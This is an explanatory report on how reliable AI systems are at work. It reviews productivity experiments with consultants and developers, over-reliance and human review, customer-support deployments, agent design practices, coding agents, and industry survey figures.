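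These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The tasks also suited AI unusually well. The programmers had to build a very basic web server, and they could see the automatic tests it had to pass, so checking the code took almost no effort.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) included a task that the model was expected to fail. When the study first came out as a working paper in September 2023, almost no rigorous field evidence existed on how generative AI affected professionals, according to the Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

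The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a firm that hires about 1% of its applicants. After measuring everyone's starting ability with a first task, the researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

Senior staff at the firm designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' daily work. Eighteen of the tasks, from creative to analytical, were within GPT-4's abilities. On these, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced clearly better answers.

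The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 did it badly, though it looked like ordinary consulting work. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right. The two groups with AI averaged about 19 percentage points lower. Lijo reports each group's accuracy and time, and the last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Group | Correct | Average time | Correct answers per hour | Wrong answers per hour |
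| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 1.37 | 0.92 |

All three groups produced correct answers at about the same rate. The AI's only effect on output was to increase the number of wrong answers per hour two- to fourfold, so a manager who counted finished cases would have seen an improvement.

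Lijo calculated that the AI was worth using on this task only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer for less than the cost of about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. That is longer than the whole task took without AI, but a wrong recommendation to a client would probably cost much more.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the result to over-reliance, meaning that people accepted the AI's output more often than its error rate justified. They call the boundary of the model's abilities a jagged frontier because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. Lijo points out that the data also fit a less worrying explanation. A wrong answer in an experiment has little consequence for a consultant, so even one who knew exactly how often GPT-4 failed might have checked very little. An experiment that varied the stakes, or told people the error rate, could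 show which explanation is right.

The 19-point loss was measured with GPT-4 on a single task, chosen because the model did badly on it, so it is weak evidence of how often people lose accuracy by using AI. Current models would probably get that case right. The consultants' difficulty in recognising a task that the model does badly seems more likely to last. They were working in their own field, and the group that received the overview of prompting did worst.

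### Programmers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied programmers doing their own work, whereas the consultants did tasks written for an experiment. METR ran the trial with 16 developers who had contributed for an average of five years to large, mature projects with strict standards for new code.

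Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks that took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to work without AI.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

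The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of the AI, even after using it for weeks. A company that relied on their estimates would have recorded a gain of 20% when it had lost almost as much.

Becker and colleagues identified low reliability as one of five likely causes. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time.

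They were also very fast without help. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, as the break-even formula would predict for work that takes little time by hand. A newcomer to the project might have saved time with the same tool at the same success rate.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they kept using it even though it slowed them down. That can be a sensible trade for a worker, but the saved effort won't appear in an employer's time sheets.

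### What 246 tasks can show

Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and reproduced the 19% figure, which describes the effect on a typical task because METR averaged the logarithms of the times. Total hours, which matter more for payroll, rose by 24%. The two figures differ because times varied more with AI than without it. The 24% figure includes a correction for the tasks assigned to AI, which happened to be somewhat harder. Without that correction, the increase is 34%.

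With only 16 developers, the uncertainty also depends on the statistical method. Lijo used a method designed for small samples and got an interval for the 19% figure that runs from just below zero to 42%, so the trial does not quite rule out that AI had no effect on speed.

The data also cannot show how many tasks AI helped with, because each developer did each task only once. Suppose two tasks took one hour and three hours with AI, and two similar ones took two hours and four hours without it. AI may have saved an hour on each task (one hour instead of two, three instead of four). Or it may have saved three hours on one task and added an hour to the other (one hour instead of four, three instead of two). The average saving is one hour in both cases.

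Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks in METR's trial. These are the lowest and highest shares that fit the data, according to a statistical technique called Makarov bounds. A company that could identify the tasks where AI helps in advance might have gained from a tool that slowed its developers on average.

Another team testing other developers might also get a different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, assumes that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find an effect on time ranging from a 55% reduction to a 193% increase. The reanalysis estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers on average.

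### Trials without volunteers

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which had begun in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and this time AI cut their time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the newly recruited developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

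METR considers these figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the estimate.

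Two other changes may have affected the results. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, though the trials can't show by how much. The slowdown in the first trial therefore applies mostly to older, weaker models.

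An experiment that gives everyone AI avoids having to find people willing to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same model-training script. Each had eight working hours and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

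The pilot shows how much a better model helps people who already use AI, but not how either group would have done without AI. The task was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time a script, so a failed idea wastes little more than the minutes needed to run it. The gain from a better model might be smaller for a legal memo, which still needs a careful reader.

These experiments suggest that measured gains in speed go out of date quickly, usually because the models improve. There is less reason to expect the misjudgment in the first METR trial to fade, because it comes from people rather than models. Developers who overestimated the help they got from a weak tool could make the same mistake with a strong one, although it would do less harm. Better models also create a new difficulty, because reviewers have fewer errors to find and more correct answers that they could wrongly change.

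### Reviewers who make a good system worse

Reviewers can overrule right answers as well as miss wrong ones, which the calculations about checking so far have not included. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's wrong answers but also changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 answers.

| AI's success rate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Success rate after review |
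| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 240 | 60 | 78% |
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 84% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

If *r* is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer corrects and *s* the share of right answers they spoil, review raises accuracy when the AI's success rate is below *r*/(*r* + *s*) and lowers it above that point, which is about 86% in this example. A company that responds to a 90% success rate by having someone approve every output could end up with less accurate work and a larger wage bill.

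Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result.

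Groups lost accuracy on decisions, such as whether an image was fake, and did better on creative tasks, though only about a tenth of the measured effects came from these. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most tested older systems that classify or predict, so the average loss of 0.23 can't be applied to current language models. The underlying problem remains, because it depends on whether people can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

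How often reviewers change right answers to wrong ones depends on how they check. A clerk who compares an invoice total with the scanned invoice will rarely change a correct total, while a manager who thinks a forecast looks too high may often change a correct one. If the reviewer in the example changed 1% of right answers to wrong ones instead of 10%, review would help until the system was right about 98% of the time. A company could get closer to that 1% rate by requiring reviewers to cite a source for every correction.

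People can also get much worse results with an AI system than it achieves alone. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used other sources such as a search engine. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not use correct suggestions from the model.

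The models in that experiment are old now, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a vendor's test with complete, well-written inputs would still overstate how well a tool works for customers who don't know which details matter.

AI help can also make work better but slower. Lijo cites an experiment in which physicians using AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. A hospital that judged the tool by time saved would have rejected it, although the extra two minutes may well be worthwhile in a serious case.

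### Showing confidence and sources

Researchers can test over-reliance on AI by planting errors, so that they know which answers people should reject. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The experiment was small and the planted error rate was high, but the doctors knew the subject and still accepted some of the bad advice.

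Training may not be enough, and many designers have instead tried to change what the user sees. One option is to have the AI explain its answers. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), found that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

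How a model words its doubts also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Such wording helps only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong, which was often not the case in Ahuja's tests.

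In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people's reliance on an AI. Explanations made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources. They also relied less on them when an explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that many people notice problems visible on the page.

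Over-reliance on AI may often be a decision about effort. Lijo cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), which found that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake. A link to the right paragraph of a contract makes checking easier, while an explanation that only sounds plausible gives people a reason to skip it. Sources help only if they are real and people open them, so a tool that cites passages that don't support its claims could make over-reliance worse.

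Some errors are also much easier to see than others. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, some drafts contained a figure that belonged to another company, so the same number appeared twice on the page. The reviewer caught 89% of these errors when it could look up between one and nine lines of the accounts. It caught only 44% to 67% of the other kinds, such as a figure from the wrong quarter, which looked normal. If people behave similarly, they will tend to miss the errors that look most like correct work, and a low number of complaints may be a poor guide to how many errors there are.

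What reviewers are told about the system's record can also harm their work, as the false 3% error rate did in the same experiment. Lijo cites similar results for AI models that grade other models' work, which were still swayed by earlier scores after being told to disregard them. In a study of AI code review, removing misleading background information restored the AI's ability to find faults, but warning the AI did not. Nobody has shown that human reviewers react the same way, but a company could easily test this by hiding the system's accuracy figures from half of its reviewers, planting a few errors and comparing how many each half finds.

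## What happens when imperfect systems are put into service

Experiments usually last a few hours or weeks, and the researchers choose the tasks. A company that puts an AI system into service decides which work it gets, who sees the output and what happens after a failure. Customer support is the best-studied case, because companies log every chat, count the problems each worker solves and ask customers for ratings.

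### An assistant for support staff

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on an early GPT model read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions and the budget for licences was limited, so members of the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how workers' output changed after they got the tool with the change among workers who didn't have it yet. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The average chat, which had taken 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter,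 and workers handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction barely changed.

Managers decided who got the tool when, so the comparison is not a true experiment. But an earlier pilot had picked 22 workers at random, and their gains were about the same size. Simply comparing workers who had the tool with those who never got it would greatly overstate the tool's effect. The first group solved 2.5 problems an hour and the second solved 1.7, but most of that 47% gap had other causes. The workers who got the tool were already solving 2.0 an hour before they had it, and support staff get faster with experience.

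The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. Staff with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who did not. The developers had trained the model to favour the replies of the company's best performers, so it probably passed their habits on to beginners. The best workers had little to learn from it, and the quality of their chats fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted decent suggestions when they would otherwise have written something better.

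Workers followed only 38% of the suggestions. They might have rejected some correct ones that were no better than what they were about to type. But even if all the rejected suggestions were useless, the tool could still save time, because it read the chat automatically and workers only had to read its suggestion. If reading a suggestion takes 5 seconds and writing a reply takes 45, the break-even success rate is 11%. At 38%, the tool saves an average of 12 seconds per reply, and customers never see the rejected suggestions.

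This arithmetic depends on the worker recognising a bad suggestion in 5 seconds, which is harder for a beginner. Beginners still solved a larger share of problems with the tool, so the suggestions they accepted must usually have been better than their own ideas. The tool also made no suggestions when it had too little training data for a situation, which spared workers some of the worst guesses.

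*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test of a similar assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of 5,940 recently hired chat workers had access to it. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant made service faster and more pleasant without solving more problems.

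These effects are small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that the effects were roughly four times as large in the chats where workers used them.

With the assistant, the top fifth of workers got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back. Alibaba's workers handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used the tool. It may have interrupted a routine that already worked. Two companies with different products and customers have now found some loss of quality among their best staff. A firm could give the tool to new staff and let experienced people switch it off.

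### When the AI answers the customer

Many companies now let an AI agent talk to customers directly and pass on the cases it can't handle. Fin, made by the company formerly called Intercom, is one of the most widely used. When Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it would buy the company for about $3.6 billion, it said Fin's agents resolve 76% of support requests on average. Earlier in the year, Intercom had reported an average of 67% across more than 7,000 customers. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* gives 40% to 60% as typical for new deployments and 60% to 80% for mature ones.

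All of these figures come from the vendor, and the definition of "resolved" is generous. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who gives up therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin deducts the resolution.

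Fin charges $0.99 per resolution, so the definition of a resolution affects customers' bills as well as the company's advertising. The company had said at an event that a conversation would not count as a resolution if a member of staff replied after Fin. One customer, bosbeest (2025), objected in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* when the company withdrew that statement. These conversations do count if the end user hasn't asked for more help.

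The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Fin's *Sunday Edition #15* (2026) reports that Fin took part in 97% of the company's own support conversations and resolved 83% of those, or 81% of the total. A company whose agent takes part in only half of its conversations could advertise the same 83% while resolving about 40% of the total.

An AI agent with a 76% resolution rate may hand the other 24% of requests to staff rather than get them wrong. If a company gets 1,000 requests, its agent might resolve 760 and hand over 240. A customer who waits a minute before reaching a person loses very little, so the agent's value depends mainly on how many of the 760 were really resolved. If a chat with staff costs $5, each counted resolution saves about $4, for a total of $3,048. But if 60 of those customers left with a wrong answer, and each one costs the company $50 in lost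 business, the company loses $3,000, almost the whole saving. Two agents with the same resolution rate could therefore differ by about $3,000 in what they save the company.

An AI agent that promptly handed over every case it couldn't solve would be useful at almost any success rate, since doing a quarter of the work is better than doing none. Intercom's *Transformation in action* describes how the company put its agent, Fin, into wide use on its own support when Fin resolved just over a quarter of requests. The company started with common questions that only needed information and added harder ones later.

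Human staff leave problems unsolved too. At Alibaba, customers came back about the same problem within three days after 38% of chats with a person. Fin's 76% can't be compared directly with this result, because Alibaba uses a stricter measure and its staff see only the customers whom an earlier chatbot failed to help. Still, the result suggests that a company should measure its own staff in the same way before it sets a threshold for the AI.

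*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) gives independent evidence about handovers from another field experiment at Alibaba. It compares chats that an AI agent handled on its own, with people ready to take over, to chats that people handled from start to finish.

- When the agent finished without a handover, customers were no more likely to come back, but they gave lower ratings, probably because they liked its style less.
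- When the agent reached the limit of its abilities and handed over, neither repeat contacts nor ratings differed detectably from those of human chats.
- When software detected that the customer was already frustrated and called in a person, the rate of repeat contacts was 6 percentage points higher and ratings were 0.93 points lower.

When staff stepped in before the software called them, they could solve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. The timing of a handover therefore seems to matter a great deal, and an agent that hands over early may do better than one that keeps trying. But some of the frustrated customers might have been unhappy with anyone, so an earlier handover might not recover the full 0.93 points.

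In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

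Klarna kept most of its automation, so its reversal is weak evidence that AI support fails, though it is often taken as proof. The reversal shows that a system can score well at launch and still have a problem that management later considers serious. Average satisfaction can look fine while a small group, such as customers with a disputed payment, has a very bad experience.

### Ten steps, then a person

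Most other uses of agents produce no ratings or resolution counts, so the best evidence comes from the people who build the agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners. Of the survey responses, 86 described agents in production or in a pilot, in fields from banking to healthcare.

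About 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Short runs have fewer steps where an error can spoil the result, and they make it easier to find where something went wrong. The benefit depends on the person checking the earlier steps, not just approving the next one.

People do most of the checking of AI agents' output. Of the respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% said that experts, operators or users verify the output, and 52% used a second language model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also had human reviewers. Some of these teams had experts review the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

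Just over half of the agents serve the company's own employees, and 40% serve outside customers. Several teams said they chose to start internally because a wrong answer does less harm when it goes to a colleague than to a customer. Two-thirds of respondents accept waits of minutes or longer, since a person might not get to the task until the next day.

When asked to rank their difficulties, 38% of respondents put core technical performance first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. The survey question gives this conclusion limited support, because the technical performance category also includes speed and the ability to handle more users, and only 29 people answered. The interviews are more convincing. Teams described failures that became more common as tasks got more complex, and they spent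 months building test cases because none existed for their work.

The study covers only systems that reached users. Nobody counted the steps of the projects that failed, so the study can't show whether short runs made these projects succeed. Many of the participants also came from the researchers' professional networks. The data date from 2025, and teams with newer models may allow longer runs.

### Building around an unreliable model

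The teams in these interviews made their agents dependable mostly by restricting what the model could do. Sixteen of the 20 fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. The model has some freedom within each stage but can't skip any.

A stricter approach gives whole steps to ordinary software. IBM's *Flexible by design, reliable by proof* describes a purchasing process in which fixed rules check the budget, route approvals, issue the order and match the invoice, while an AI agent recommends suppliers, drafts contracts and investigates problems. If a model succeeds at 95% of steps, a process of ten such steps works about 60% of the time. If rules handle seven of those steps without error, the process works about 86% of the time (0.95^3) with the same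 model. But fixed rules stall on anything their authors didn't expect, such as an invoice in a new format, and companies wanted AI to handle such cases.

Some companies limit the amount at stake instead. Salesforce quotes a consultant whose clients let agents settle small claims alone but require a person's approval above a set value. Deming's rule gives a way to choose that value. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 2% of claims, each wrong payment loses the full amount, and a check costs $4. Checking is worthwhile when 2% of the claim exceeds $4, so a person should approve every claim above $200. At a 5% error rate, the limit would fall to $80. Anyone who learns of a fixed $200 limit can evade it by splitting a $600 claim into four $150 claims.

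Other designs keep errors from taking effect. One team in the Pan study gave its agent permission to read the company's live systems but not to change them, so the agent writes a bug report and an engineer decides what to do. Others let the agent make changes only in an isolated copy, where the result must pass rule-based checks before it goes live. These limits matter most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or an email. If a process has only one such step, requiring approval for it takes little effort, and the agent's mistakes in the other steps can be undone.

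Handing uncertain cases to a person depends on how well the system's confidence identifies its errors, and models with similar success rates can differ a lot in this. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of hospital records. In one type of audit, an agent decides whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan and states its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required a person to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose the more accurate model would therefore have needed about a third more review.

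Those review shares are high for such a small improvement. A reviewer who made no mistakes and picked cases at random would need to see only about 12% of them to get from 72.8% to 76%. Part of the difference must come from the statistical margin that Chatrath and colleagues require before accepting a system, and the rest probably comes from how they model the review. The study replayed past cases without real reviewers, so the ranking of the two models is more useful than the exact percentages.

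Companies also test agents before release, but 15 of the 20 teams in the Pan study had no set of test cases with known answers. They relied on expert feedback, or showed two versions to different users and compared the results. Without such test cases, it is hard to notice when a vendor's update breaks something. One team kept an old model running beside the new one because the update had disrupted its agent. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering and surveyed another 80. They also found that an agent's behaviour can change when its developers have changed nothing.

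A company needs many test cases to detect a drop in an AI agent's reliability. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 95% to 90%, which doubles its errors, and the company tests it on 100 past cases. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will get 93 or fewer right in 23% of such tests, and one that succeeds 90% of the time will get 93 or more right in 21% of them. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from a score of 93 about whether the update did damage.

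Vendors describe these safeguards confidently but rarely publish data on their effects. IBM and Salesforce do not report how many errors fixed rules or approval limits prevented. The Alibaba handover results are more informative than most because they compare results from live chats with those of human staff.

### Code that only has to pass

Programming is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a 50 to 90 percent success rate is too low for business. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which programmers used only 27% to 46% of its suggestions. Companies bought such tools anyway and now rely on agents that write whole features. According to Lyu and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Claude Code agent wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*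 (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 agent-written changes a week after human review.

Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which automatic checks give quick feedback. A program either compiles or doesn't, and a test suite can run in minutes. An insurance team in the same study learned about its agent's errors only much later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

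The table shows what share of the code that passes testing is still faulty. It assumes that the tests pass all correct code and catch a fixed share of faulty code, that the agent tries again whenever its code fails, and that the tries are independent.

| Agent's success rate per try | Tests catch 90% of faults | Tests catch 50% of faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 70% | 4% | 18% |
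| 90% | 1% | 5% |

With good tests, an agent that fails half the time delivers code that is right 91% of the time, without anyone spending time on the failures. A reviewer who then catches half of the remaining faults would cut the share of faulty code to about 5%. With poor tests, the same agent delivers faulty code a third of the time. An agent with a 50% success rate and good tests does better than one with a 70% success rate and poor tests.

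Coding is much stronger evidence against requiring high reliability from the model than against requiring it from the whole process. Stripe's customers presumably expect payments to work far more than 90% of the time, and the company still has people review each change. The agent's success rate can be low because tests and reviewers can catch its errors before they reach customers.

Reviewers may become the weak point as agents write more code. The people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that writing code now took less effort, while reviewing it and evaluating the agents took more. Some worried that code was entering their systems faster than anyone could understand it. They also warned that teams can start treating tests as the definition of correct behaviour just because they exist. If a test checks the wrong thing, an agent that passes it looks the same as one that solved the problem.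 These are opinions from people who build such agents, and 55 of the 80 survey respondents came from an online platform that recruits study participants, so the findings are weak evidence of how often the problems occur.

The share of code an agent writes is also a poor measure of its value. A company could merge thousands of agent-written changes a week and still gain little if people spend the saved time reviewing them. Widespread use is better evidence that the tools are worth having, because programmers can stop using them, though the programmers in METR's first trial kept using tools that slowed them down.

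### What people bring to the model

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models for coding and many other kinds of work. Its January 2026 report estimated that when companies' software sent tasks to Claude automatically, Claude succeeded at around 60% of those that would take a person less than an hour and around 45% of those that would take more than five. The estimated success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours, compared with about 19 hours in the chat application.

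The same models did much better on long tasks in the chat application, where a person can correct a misunderstanding, add a missing detail or break the job into parts. This fits the argument that an approval step makes a low success rate tolerable. The comparison isn't fair, though, because people also choose which tasks to bring. Someone who has seen Claude fail at tax questions stops asking them, so that failure disappears from the next month's data. Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, so any error it couldn't recognise counted as a success.

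The same kind of selection can mislead a company about its own staff. Suppose a support team gets 600 easy requests that take 5 minutes each and 400 hard ones that take 15, an average of 9 minutes. An agent then resolves 500 of the easy ones. The staff are left with 100 easy requests and 400 hard ones, so their average rises to 13 minutes even though they work as fast as before. A manager who compared this with the agent's quick replies might conclude that the staff had become slow and that the agent should take on the hard requests too. Only a random split of similar requests between staff and agent would test that conclusion.

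Errors that nobody has found are harder to allow for. A customer who accepts a wrong answer about a warranty doesn't come back to question it, and may never learn that it was wrong. A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are about 60. Together the reviewers found 50, so about 10 remain.

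The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. That is likely when a wrong figure looks normal, so the true number of undetected errors is probably higher than 10.

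## What companies say in surveys about reliability

Few companies publish how often their AI systems go wrong, so articles about AI reliability tend to quote surveys and forecasts instead. The usual figures, none of which is an error rate, are that 95% of generative AI pilots bring no return, that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects, and that AI has already cost large firms $4.4 billion.

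### Ninety-five percent of pilots

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues for Project NANDA, a research group at MIT. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, they examined over 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

According to the report's summary, as quoted in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, 95% of organisations get "zero return" and 5% of integrated pilots earn millions. The first figure is a share of organisations, while the second is a share of pilots. Neither category covers a pilot with a modest return, such as one that saves $50,000 a year.

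Challapally and colleagues also found that about 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI system built or bought for a specific purpose, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore went on to use the system. The 95% figure is the share of all organisations without such a system in production, not the failure rate of pilots.

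The report defined success as a measurable effect on profit and loss, and a useful tool can easily fail to have one. If a support team solves 15% more problems per hour, as in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the company's accounts don't change until it handles more customers or employs fewer people.

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures mostly on what they call a learning gap, meaning that most systems don't retain feedback or adapt to their context. This is partly a complaint about reliability, since a tool that doesn't retain feedback may keep charging freight to the wrong account after being corrected. But the researchers did not measure how often such errors happen. Moses (2026) nevertheless writes in *AI Is More Confident Than Ever. That Doesn't Mean It's More Reliable* that 95% of pilots fail to deliver measurable returns "due to a lack of reliability". Moses runs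 Monte Carlo, a company that sells software for monitoring data and AI systems.

### Gartner's 40%

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls.

The same announcement includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees on how much their organisations had invested in agentic AI (19% said a significant amount, 42% a conservative amount). None of the reported answers concern cancellations, and Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at its 40% forecast.

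One of its analysts, Anushree Verma, did criticise the models as too immature to pursue complex goals alone or follow nuanced instructions over time. That was a reasonable view in mid-2025, but agents can now finish far longer software tasks, so the criticism is weaker. She also said that many of the projects never needed an agent, which doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

Cancelling 40% of projects might also be sensible. Verma described most of them as early experiments. If a pilot costs $50,000 and a successful one is worth $500,000, a company could cancel eight out of ten and still double its money.

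Gartner (2025) also surveyed marketing-technology leaders. Among those with agents in pilots or production, 45% said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Half of all the leaders surveyed said their organisations lacked the technical and data set-up that agents need. High expectations may have contributed to the disappointment, since 89% of those piloting or using agents expected significant benefits.

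### EY's $4.4 billion

In mid-2025, the consulting and accounting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives who had some responsibility for AI at companies with annual revenues above $1 billion. In EY's *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), 99% of the executives reported financial losses from AI-related risks, with an estimated average loss of $4.4 million per company.

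Allwork.Space's *AI Adoption Costs Big Companies $4.4 Billion In Early Losses, EY Finds* (2025) converted the average loss into a total of $4.4 billion, which Moses repeats. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* puts the total at $4.3 billion. Both totals cover only the companies in the survey. The average loss of $4.4 million is less than half a percent of annual revenue for any of them, and 79% of the executives surveyed said AI had improved efficiency and productivity.

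The most common problems were breaches of AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). The electricity a company's AI uses can make it miss its climate targets even if every answer is right. Ordinary wrong answers are not among these three, although the Singapore edition of EY's release, *Organizations advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), mentions hallucinations (confident false statements).

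EY, which sells advice on AI governance, ran the survey itself. It reports that companies with real-time monitoring were 65% more likely to see improved cost savings, but well-run companies may simply be better at both monitoring and saving money. The loss estimate also comes from executives with a weak grasp of AI risk controls. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right, and only 6% of chief executives did.

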